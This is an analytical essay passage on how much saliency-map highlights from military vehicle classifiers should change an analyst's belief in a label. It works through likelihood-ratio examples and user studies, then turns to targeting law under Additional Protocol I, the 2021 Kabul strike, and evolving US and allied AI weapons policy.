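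- Colin and colleagues (2022) ran three tests in which people predicted a classifier's answers. Maps helped when the classifier had a bias and when it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help when it kept confusing two similar species of fox.

Better-looking maps may not protect people from these errors. In a 2023 study that Müller describes, well-placed and easily interpreted maps led participants to agree with the classifier whether or not it was right. Another 2023 study found that maps made people agree more with the classifier when it was unsure and less when it was confident. People could well be more likely to accept a launcher label with a score of 52% if a map neatly highlights the tube, though neither study involved military images.

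The 2025 study by Kares and colleagues counted both expecting a wrong label to be right and expecting a right label to be wrong in one error rate. It therefore doesn't show whether saliency maps increase the acceptance of wrong labels.

### Tasks where maps helped

According to Müller, saliency maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias in a classifier. Maps made participants more likely to report that a classifier relied on an irrelevant cue and less likely to recommend a biased one, although they still didn't reject biased classifiers completely. Professional developers also said maps helped them form and test ideas about what a network had learned, but some stopped looking for other faults after finding an apparent problem in a few examples.

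Maps also helped people learn to distinguish similar categories when teachers used them as feedback during training. In *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Vasu, Hu and colleagues tested saliency maps in a search task with 476 online participants. The maps showed which parts of each result resembled the example picture. For objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes, participants found an average of 18.9 matching pictures with maps and 17.7 without. The evidence for this gain is weak (p = 0.09), and the researchers chose the object classes after a pilot study suggested where maps would help.

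In most of these tasks, a highlight's location alone was informative. A highlight on snow or a caption can show what is wrong, but the highlights for two similar foxes may be in the same place.

### From online participants to image analysts

At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review tested lay people, and 69% used everyday images. Only 9% tested experts in the subject of the images. An analyst who knows what a launcher looks like can reject some wrong labels without a saliency map, so the error rates of people judging unfamiliar dog breeds don't apply to analysts.

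Expertise doesn't reliably prevent the problem. In medical studies, saliency maps usually did not make experts more accurate. In one study, the maps led physicians to diagnose disease in normal images.

The closest evidence on military operators comes from mine hunting with synthetic aperture sonar, which forms images from sound much as SAR does from radio waves. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) compared operators working alone, with a classifier, and with a classifier and heat maps. The heat maps slowed the operators down and did not improve their classifications, though half the operators saw some use in the maps. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment* reports the same outcome from similar tests, which measured correct classifications, false alarms and response time.

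The findings about the maps themselves, such as the false alarms, still apply to analysts because they don't depend on who is looking. Analysts probably also need advance knowledge of a fault to detect it. An analyst who has heard that a classifier tends to rely on bare earth knows what to look for, and developers could give that warning based on their background tests.

Analysts have less of an advantage with radar images, which are harder to check by eye. A useful trial would give trained analysts radar images with labels that the researchers know to be right or wrong, show saliency maps to only some of the analysts, and count the wrong labels each group accepted.

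## How much a highlight over a vehicle should change belief

To find out how much a highlight should affect analysts' decisions, developers need to count how often it falls on the vehicle when the label is right and how often it does when the label is wrong. Counting the wrong labels that analysts accept would show how saliency maps actually affect those decisions.

### The likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical example, a classifier is right in 80% of the cases where it reports a launcher. Its saliency map highlights the vehicle in 95% of the right calls and 90% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of the highlight is how many times as likely it is to appear when the call is right as when it is wrong, which here is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

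To update a belief, the operator turns it into odds and multiplies by the ratio. If $E$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{right})}{P(E\mid \text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

A belief of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The highlight raises the odds to 4.22 to 1, which is a belief of 80.9%. The table compares this with a highlight that misses the vehicle, and with a second, independent sensor:

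| Evidence | If the label is right | If it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight on the vehicle | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 80.9% |
| Highlight off the vehicle | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| Second sensor agrees | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 94.7% |

Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 launcher calls, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The highlight falls on the vehicle in 760 of the right calls and 180 of the wrong ones. Of the 940 calls with the highlight on the vehicle, 760 are right, or 80.9%.

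A misplaced highlight lowers belief by 13 points, while one on the vehicle raises it by less than one point. Some imbalance is unavoidable when most highlights fall on the vehicle, because the operator's beliefs after seeing the map must average to the initial 80%. Even if all 60 misplaced highlights belonged to wrong calls, a highlight on the vehicle would raise belief only to 85.1%.

### Measured rates

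Measuring these rates requires a rule for when a highlight counts as "on the vehicle". *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) uses three measures: the share of the highlight that lies on the object, the share of the object that the highlight covers, and the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. If a vehicle covers 1,000 pixels and 180 of the highlight's 200 pixels lie on it, the measures are 0.90, 0.18 and 0.18, so the same map could pass or fail depending on the rule.

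None of the radar studies described earlier reports how often highlights fell on the vehicle for right and for wrong labels. The clearest figures come from breast screening. Hoang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LENS*, trained a network to label mammograms as normal, benign or in need of recall. On 193 test images, they compared its map of suspicious regions with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. The beliefs in the table again start from 80%:

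| What counts as a hit | Right labels (140) | Wrong labels (53) | Ratio and belief after a hit | Ratio and belief after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map's strongest point is inside a box | 86.5% | 36.5% | 2.37, 90.5% | 0.21, 46.0% |
| At least one of the eight strongest cells touches a box | 92.2% | 53.8% | 1.71, 87.3% | 0.17, 40.3% |

These changes are much larger than in the launcher example, so a map can be useful evidence in some settings. But with only 53 wrong labels, the 36.5% could easily be off by 13 points either way, so the first ratio could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.7. The map is also part of the network's own calculation, unlike the post-hoc maps that most ATR proposals use.

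A highlight over a vehicle is probably weaker evidence that the label is right than a highlight over a lesion, mainly because a vehicle sits in the middle of its cut-out and is easy to hit, while a lesion fills only a small part of a mammogram. Some of the network's errors on mammograms were also abnormalities that it labelled normal, and a map is unlikely to peak on something the network has missed. An operator reviewing launcher calls doesn't see that kind of error, because the software has already found the vehicle. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* separates missed objects from objects that the detector finds in the right place but labels wrongly, such as a lorry labelled as a launcher.

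The size of the gap also depends on how the display draws the map. Hoang and colleagues found that 84.6% of the annotated area scored above the image's average when the label was right, and 79.2% when it was wrong. A display that coloured everything above that average in red would make the maps for right and wrong labels look much more alike than the table suggests.

The contrast may be even stronger for photographs that are unusually hard to classify. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied Grad-CAM to 100 photographs from a collection selected because an earlier network had misclassified them. The classifier labelled only six correctly. In about 70% of the others, the highlight missed the object altogether. Six correct labels are too few to estimate how often the highlight misses the object when the label is right. If that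 rate were 5%, a misplaced highlight would lower belief that the label is correct from 80% to 22%.

This benefit shrinks when software locates the object first. In the same study, one network design labelled 7.4% of the photographs correctly when given the whole image, and 22.3% when built into an object detector. ATR software already crops the image to each candidate vehicle, so it probably prevents many of the errors that a misplaced highlight would reveal.

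Other evidence is less encouraging. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) compared average integrated gradients maps for right and wrong labels. The averages differed clearly on artificial images, but the paper reports no obvious pattern on real-world data, including X-rays. An average can hide differences between individual maps, so this result doesn't show that the likelihood ratio was 1.

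### Why a map is not a second source

The second sensor in the example raises belief to 94.7% because it gathers new data about the vehicle. The software computes a saliency map from the same image and classifier that produced the label, so the map adds no new data.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a formal version of this point. Let $R$ be the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with certain information, knowing exactly how often each combination of evidence and truth occurs. If $X$ is the image, $\hat Y$ the label and $Z$ any explanation calculated from those two, then

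$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z} = R_{X,\hat Y}$$

The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the map $Z$ because the map contains no information beyond what is in the image $X$ and the classifier's output $\hat Y$. An attribution method also uses the classifier's weights, but these stay fixed while the classifier is in service, so the map is still a fixed calculation from the image. Methods such as LIME and RISE add random sampling, which carries no information about the vehicle.

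Taken literally, the theorem rules out too much. Guo and colleagues note that even the label is worthless to an ideal reasoner who has all the classifier's inputs. Real operators need the label because they can't extract everything from a radar image. They certainly can't work out what a network would do with the image, so a faithful map could show them something new about the classifier, for example that its score depended on bare earth.

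A saliency map that depends only on the image should not change the belief of an operator who already has the image. Guided backpropagation comes close to this case on some networks, where its maps trace edges the operator can already see.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested a map of this kind, which marked the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier. People judged whether labels were right, and all of them could see the classifier's score. They were right 72.1% of the time with these maps, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 72.4% with no map, and 76.1% with three similar training images instead of a map. The gain from training images fits the argument, since they gave people information that wasn't in the photograph.

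Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME rated as important improved people's accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words improved it by 7. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than information about the model.

An operator who treats a map like a second sensor will trust wrong labels too much. In the launcher example, the operator's belief in the label would rise to 94.7% whenever the highlight fell on the vehicle. The operator would expect about 50 of the 940 calls with such a highlight to be wrong, but 180 would be.

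The classifier's score can lead to double counting as well. Here is another invented set of 1,000 launcher calls:

| Classifier's score | Right calls | Wrong calls | Highlight on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 570 | 30 | 90% of both |
| Low | 230 | 170 | 50% of both |

Across all calls, the highlight falls on the vehicle in 78.5% of the correct calls and 56% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. But an operator who can see the score already knows which row applies, and within each row the ratio is 1, so the map adds no information. Some of the difference in the mammography figures could have arisen this way, because Hoang and colleagues did not group them by the network's confidence.

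The second sensor's 20% also has to be the rate at which it agrees with the classifier's wrong calls, which may be higher than the rate at which it mistakes lorries in general for launchers. A crane lorry that a radar classifier mistakes for a launcher could look like one to a thermal camera too. If the sensor agreed with 60% of the wrong calls, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and belief would rise only to 85.7%.

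### Looking at the vehicle and recognising a launcher

A highlight on the vehicle may support the claim that the classifier responded to the vehicle, but an operator wants to know whether it responded to features that separate a launcher from a lorry. Both have a cab, wheels and a long chassis, so a classifier that relied on those parts would produce a faithful highlight on either one.

Boggust and colleagues call a wrong label a "confuser" when its highlight closely matches the object. Their examples include a snowplough truck classified as a pickup and a moped classified as a motor scooter. In Zhang and colleagues' example, maps highlight a Laysan albatross in much the same way whether the network labels it correctly or calls it a frigatebird. *Finer-CAM* (2025) attributes such matches to the fact that many cues contribute to a class but only a few distinguish it from similar classes. In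 three studies, maps failed to help people when the label was wrong, and Müller suggests this was because the maps for right and wrong labels looked almost identical.

A highlight over a vehicle does not by itself establish even the weaker claim that the classifier responded to the vehicle. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) added noise to objects and backgrounds to measure how much different networks depended on each. The networks differed greatly in this dependence, but their Grad-CAM maps overlapped the objects to a similar degree.

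A more precise highlight could be better evidence. Suppose the map highlights the launch tube in 60% of correct launcher calls and something tube-like in 15% of wrong ones. The ratio is 4, so belief that the vehicle is a launcher rises from 80% to 94.1%. But if many of the wrong calls are crane lorries, the map may highlight the boom, which an operator could easily mistake for a tube. If that raised the rate among wrong calls to 50%, the ratio would be 1.2 and belief would rise to only 82.8%.

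A highlight on only part of an object can also raise doubts about its label. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a network labels a tiger shark as a hammerhead, and the map highlights only the tail. When the network labels the shark correctly, the map covers the whole body. The paper suggests that the tail highlight would make a user sceptical of the hammerhead label. An operator might likewise question a launcher label if the map highlighted only the rear wheels. However, one example doesn't show how often such highlights accompany correct labels.

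### What a misplaced highlight is worth

The best argument for saliency maps is that an operator who sees a misplaced highlight knows to look again. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the answer. A line drawn through a maze does this because anyone can follow it to the exit. Fok and Weld write that highlighted features rarely allow such a check and at best reveal an obvious mismatch that lets the person disregard the AI's recommendation.

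Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can help without verifying the answer, because a sign that the model is unreliable can lead people to make better use of other information. A misplaced highlight can help in this way. A highlight on bare earth gives the operator a reason to consult another sensor or test the label on other backgrounds, even though it doesn't show what the vehicle is. In the launcher example, disregarding the label would usually be a mistake, because two-thirds of the calls with misplaced highlights are right.

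Correct classifications with highlights that miss the vehicle are false alarms, which can happen for several reasons. The map may be unfaithful. Kares and colleagues cite the criticism that checking a highlight's position can't distinguish a fault in the map from a fault in the model. The classifier may also have used the background and been right, as in Boggust and colleagues' example of a network that recognised a snowmobile by a helmet. Sometimes the surroundings contain real evidence. A dermatologist who examined a skin-cancer classifier with Boggust and colleagues was interested in highlights around a lesion, because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. Radar pulses that bounce between a vehicle and the ground similarly produce evidence of the vehicle outside its outline.

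The number of false alarms largely determines whether the warning is useful. The table again assumes 1,000 launcher calls, 200 of them wrong. Its second row uses the mammography rates, and the last two keep the rate for wrong calls but raise the rate for right ones:

| Misplaced in right calls | Misplaced in wrong calls | Calls to check | Wrong labels among them | Wrong labels in as many random calls |
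|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| 13.5% | 63.5% | 235 | 127 | 47 |
| 40% | 63.5% | 447 | 127 | 89 |
| 60% | 63.5% | 607 | 127 | 121 |

In the second row, more than half the checks find a wrong label. In the last row, choosing calls by the map is hardly better than choosing them at random, even though the map flags just as many wrong calls. A more accurate classifier also makes false alarms outnumber the errors caught. If only 20 of the 1,000 calls were wrong, a map with the second row's rates would raise about 132 false alarms and catch 13 errors.

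The radar network was 97.6% accurate but, according to Shaya, relied on the background for six of ten vehicle types. Suppose its saliency maps highlighted the background for 60% of correct labels and all wrong ones. A background highlight would then lower belief in a label only from 97.6% to 96.1%, because about 24 correct labels would have one for each wrong label that did. The maps could still help a developer by exposing a dependence on the background that might cause many more errors on unfamiliar ground.

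Misplaced highlights should also identify wrong labels better than simpler warnings, such as a low score. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the classifier labelled about 73% of photographs correctly. A rule that accepted labels with a score of at least 55% and rejected the rest made the right decision for 80.8% of ordinary photographs. A useful trial for a vehicle classifier would check a set of labels with misplaced highlights and the same number with the lowest scores, then compare how many wrong labels each set contained.

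## Saliency maps and positive identification of a target

An operator who is sure that a vehicle is a launcher still has to decide whether attacking it would be lawful. That depends on facts outside the image, such as whose launcher it is, and the law requires the people who plan or order the attack to check them.

### The duty to verify and the rules on doubt

The main treaty rule is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and is neither civilian nor specially protected. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances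 at the time. A vehicle can therefore stop being a military objective without changing its appearance.

Article 50(1) treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, and presumes in case of doubt that they are not in military use. Its wording fits a lorry that may be carrying rockets better than a radar smear that may be either a lorry or a launcher, because the doubt about the smear is over what the object is. For the smear, the operator has to rely mainly on the duty to verify, and on Article 50(1) for any people in or near the vehicle.

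None of these articles sets a percentage. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. It also stated that commanders have to base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them, and that Article 50(1) applies only if substantial doubt remains after they have assessed that information.

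More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Russia, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, where Digital Shield's developers tested their system on aerial imagery. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined. Customary law still binds these states, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the duty to verify as a customary rule. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but doesn't accept everything in the Protocol as custom.

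The US position on doubt has changed. In 2016, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which gives the department's legal views to its personnel, stated that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. Since a revision in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is close to the Protocol's rule but may not be identical, because an analyst with one weak report of a launcher has information that points to a military objective but may still have considerable doubt.

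US forces apply positive identification as an operational standard through their rules of engagement, which are orders and can be stricter than the law. In a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on estimating collateral damage, the term means reasonable certainty that an object of attack, defined by its function and location, is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. A card issued to American ground troops in Iraq in 2003 also used the phrase "reasonable certainty" and told soldiers who lacked it to contact the next higher commander.

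A classifier's score of 91% is not a measure of that certainty, because it concerns only the type of vehicle.

### From a highlight to a lawful target

Anyone who treats a highlight on a vehicle as support for an attack is relying on four claims:

1. The map reflects the classifier. This fails if the attribution method mostly traces edges, or if the display turns weak evidence into full red.
2. The classifier used relevant features. A faithful map can still highlight a cab and wheels that a launcher shares with a lorry. It can also miss a dependence on the background, which was common in the radar classifiers that researchers tested.
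3. The label is right. The classifier may have responded to a long, tilted shape that belongs to a crane.
4. The object is a military objective now. No attribution method computes anything about this.

Failures at different steps have different consequences. An unfaithful map only removes a reason for the operator to believe the label, which may still be right. But attacking a vehicle that is not a military objective is unlawful, even if the first three claims are true.

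The fourth claim can fail in several ways. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use the 2S1 howitzer and the BMP-2, two of the ten vehicles in the MSTAR collection, so even a classifier that labels both perfectly doesn't identify which side a vehicle belongs to. Each side has also put captured vehicles into service. If a friendly crew were using a captured BMP-2, the classifier would label it correctly, and the saliency map would very possibly highlight the vehicle neatly.

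Armies also convert armoured personnel carriers into ambulances. The Protocol protects medical vehicles, but a painted red cross doesn't show on a radar image, and the ambulance may have the same hull as the combat version. The classifier would not have learned to label the ambulance differently unless its training set included such vehicles.

Surrender is even harder to verify with a saliency map, because people can surrender after the sensor has recorded the image, and the map will not change when they do. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender. Their vehicle is still enemy equipment that an army may capture or destroy, but it may not fire on the vehicle while they are inside.

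MSTAR also includes a truck and a bulldozer. Even a correct label for one of these does little to establish that it is a military target, since a farmer or builder may own the same model of vehicle. Article 52(3) applies directly to such cases. The operator needs evidence of how someone is using the vehicle, which a highlight on the bulldozer's blade does not provide.

An invented example shows how much the last step can matter. Suppose a model labels 1,000 vehicles as launchers, with the highlight on the vehicle each time. At the rates used earlier, where the highlight raised belief in the label from 80% to 80.9%, about 809 of them are launchers. Suppose also that 6% of the launchers in the area are friendly, another 4% are burnt-out wrecks, and all the wrongly labelled vehicles are civilian lorries.

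| What the vehicle is | Number of calls |
|---|---|
| Working enemy launcher | 728 |
| Friendly launcher | 49 |
| Wrecked launcher | 32 |
| Civilian lorry | 191 |

Only 72.8% of the calls are for working enemy launchers, compared with 72.0% without the map. If a system that reports the positions of friendly vehicles removed all 49 friendly launchers, 728 of the remaining 951 calls would be correct, or 76.6%. This system would raise the figure by nearly four points, compared with less than one for the map, because it adds information that the image doesn't contain. Nearly a quarter of the calls would still be mistakes, so the operator would need more evidence before anyone could claim reasonable certainty.

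After an attacker identifies a military objective, the law still requires them to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. That judgment depends on who is nearby.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces had been following Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The public findings concern how people interpreted drone video and intelligence reports, and do not involve a saliency map.

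American forces had intelligence that the Afghan branch of Islamic State was planning another attack near the airport and might use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed Ahmadi's white Corolla for about eight hours. It stopped at a place they associated with the group, and men loaded it with containers that the team took for explosives. *The New York Times* later found that the containers had probably held water.

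Each observation was consistent with both a bomber and an aid worker running errands. White Corollas are common in Kabul, and many people there carry water home in containers. The observations were also not independent, because the team chose the car partly for its model and then interpreted later observations in light of that choice.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the mistake to execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said considered this easy to miss at the time. He recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, including having someone present to challenge the team's assumptions.

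Said's finding on the law shows that people can act in good faith on the information they have and still be wrong about nearly all of it. Better resolution might have helped the team see the child, but it would not by itself have shown what was in the containers. To determine that, they needed evidence that would look different depending on whether Ahmadi was innocent.

A team could easily treat a highlight on a vehicle as another observation that fits what it already believes. The highlight appears after someone has flagged the vehicle, and it would often appear even if the label were wrong. A person assigned to challenge the team could ask how often this classifier's maps look the same for lorries, but nobody could answer without measured rates.

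### What current policy requires of explanations

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to choose technology and data that the right staff can inspect and audit, and that are "explainable by relevant personnel". Under this wording the personnel do the explaining, so an engineer who could describe how the classifier works and which images trained it might well satisfy it, even if the operator's screen showed no explanation.

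The directive separately requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to give transparent feedback on the system's status, so that operators can make informed decisions about targets. Neither requirement concerns why a classifier chose a label. A developer could offer a saliency map to meet the first, but a plausible map is easy to understand even if it is unfaithful.

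The rules on testing are more useful. Weapon systems must undergo realistic tests that give sufficient confidence that they "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", and the armed services must also test changes made after the first round of operational testing. A saliency map is part of what the operator uses. A tester could therefore reasonably check its faithfulness under these rules, and check it again after the supplier retrained the classifier, but the directive doesn't explicitly require either check.

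The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those whose software identifies possible targets for an operator to choose from, but excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Software on an analyst's workstation that recommends targets to a headquarters could therefore fall outside the directive, even if its output leads to an attack.

The directive also repeats the department's five ethical principles for AI. The "Traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how the department developed it and how it operates, with auditable methods and documentation. This requirement covers the whole system and would help an investigator find out which backgrounds were in the training set, which may be more revealing than any single saliency map.

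Allied policies use similar terms:

- NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes "explainability and traceability" among its six principles of responsible use, and calls for applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent. The strategy also mentions verification and validation, but leaves the methods to NATO and its members.
- The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in 2024 to put its ethical principles into practice. Under the principle of "understanding", the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in the means to do so. The reference to outputs makes this closer to a demand for explanations of single labels than the American wording is.
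- The ICRC, in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, called for a ban on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The position binds no state, and it concerns the weapon's effects, such as what it will strike and when, more than the reasons for a class score.

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor any of these principles names saliency maps or requires anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful. Leaving out specific techniques is reasonable, because they can go out of date while a policy is still in force. But a policy could require evidence that an explanation matches the system it describes without being tied to any technique.

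British and American officers in a coalition headquarters could look at the same overlay while working under different policies on AI. They would also have different treaty obligations, because the United Kingdom has ratified the Protocol and the United States has not. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, compares the policies of Australia's partners and finds three different formulations based on the same body of law.

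### Changes under way in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In mid-August, the department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would close the gap in the directive's scope. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover mission planning too, because it is concerned about AI-generated target lists. Either change would make the software that draws saliency maps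 for analysts more likely to fall under the directive's rules on interfaces and testing.

The Senate's version is more detailed. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require systems to give controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of "target selection data and logic". Such a record would have been simple for SAIP, the 1990s radar system, because its logic consisted of the stored template and the difference between that template and the image. For a neural network, the complete record is a very long list of multiplications. A developer might store a saliency map instead, and if the map was unfaithful, the record would contain the wrong reason.

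The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work as expected in realistic conditions. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Measuring the faithfulness of saliency maps for each vehicle type, and again after each retraining, would be hard to fit into a smaller test programme. Liang also describes the bill's path through Congress as uncertain.

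A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how a faster process would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations. He also expressed concern about any revision that compresses testing or limits operators' ability to exercise judgement. A correct label does not prevent friendly fire, so measuring classifier accuracy would not be enough to answer his question.

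In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is consistent with the law, which places the duty to verify on people. It also means an operator could be responsible for a judgement based partly on an overlay that nobody was required to test.

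International talks have not filled the gap. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the treaty and decide what to do about autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that the 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

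The agreed wording contains no standard for explanations. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a display that helps a person choose a target, because states disagree about when a system counts as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Whether explanations help a commander verify

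Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers make a legal case for explanations in *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021). They accept that the law of armed conflict doesn't regulate opaque AI directly. But people who use a weapon have to foresee what it will do, which they can't do without understanding when and why it fails. Kwik and van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque system could break the law, and they urge states to build in interpretability during development.

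Article 57(2)(b) also supports their view, because it requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. If a faithful map shows that a launcher score depends almost entirely on bare earth, an operator who sees it has good reason to stop and look again, which a label alone would not have provided.

The argument works only for faithful explanations. If the map highlights the launch tube while the classifier relies on the ground, the commander understands the system less well than before, because they now believe something false about what they previously knew they didn't understand. A legal duty to understand a system would then be a reason not to show such a map.

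Nathan Gabriel Wood is more sceptical that explainability helps operators. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), he argues that it mainly helps the people who design a system and find its faults, and is much less relevant to those who use it. He considers good teamwork between people and machines more important. He also warns that calling a system explainable may lead people to think they can use it with less risk of error. He objects to expecting too much of explainable AI, but doesn't oppose its use in the military.

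The earlier user studies fit Wood's view fairly well, since maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in a classifier. He may slightly underestimate their value to operators. In the mammography study, a map that peaked away from the abnormality was a strong sign of a wrong label, and an operator could act on a similar warning if testing had shown it to be reliable for vehicles.

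In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes predictability from understandability. A commander who knows from extensive tests that a classifier mistakes one lorry in fifty for a launcher can predict how often it will make that error without understanding why. Commanders already rely on sources they can't inspect, such as another country's intelligence service. They consider the source's record and look for confirmation elsewhere.

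Testing, however, supports predictions only for conditions like those in the test. The classifier that did well on ATRNet-STAR's familiar scenes mislabelled most images from new ones. A commander who relied on the familiar-scene result in unfamiliar country would have been badly misled. A faithful map could in principle have shown the problem, but swapping the backgrounds in test images before fielding would probably have shown it more clearly.

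A saliency map, unlike a scout, supplies no new fact about a vehicle that someone else can check. If an officer asks a scout how he knows that the vehicle is a launcher, the scout might answer that he saw the crew raise the tube.

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. A crew under fire may have only the classifier's label and the saliency overlay, and the law doesn't require checks they can't make. A headquarters that has been watching a parked vehicle for an hour can ask for a second sensor, check the positions of friendly units and run the classifier on other backgrounds, which takes a couple of seconds. If it attacks after consulting only the overlay, it will struggle to argue that it did everything feasible.
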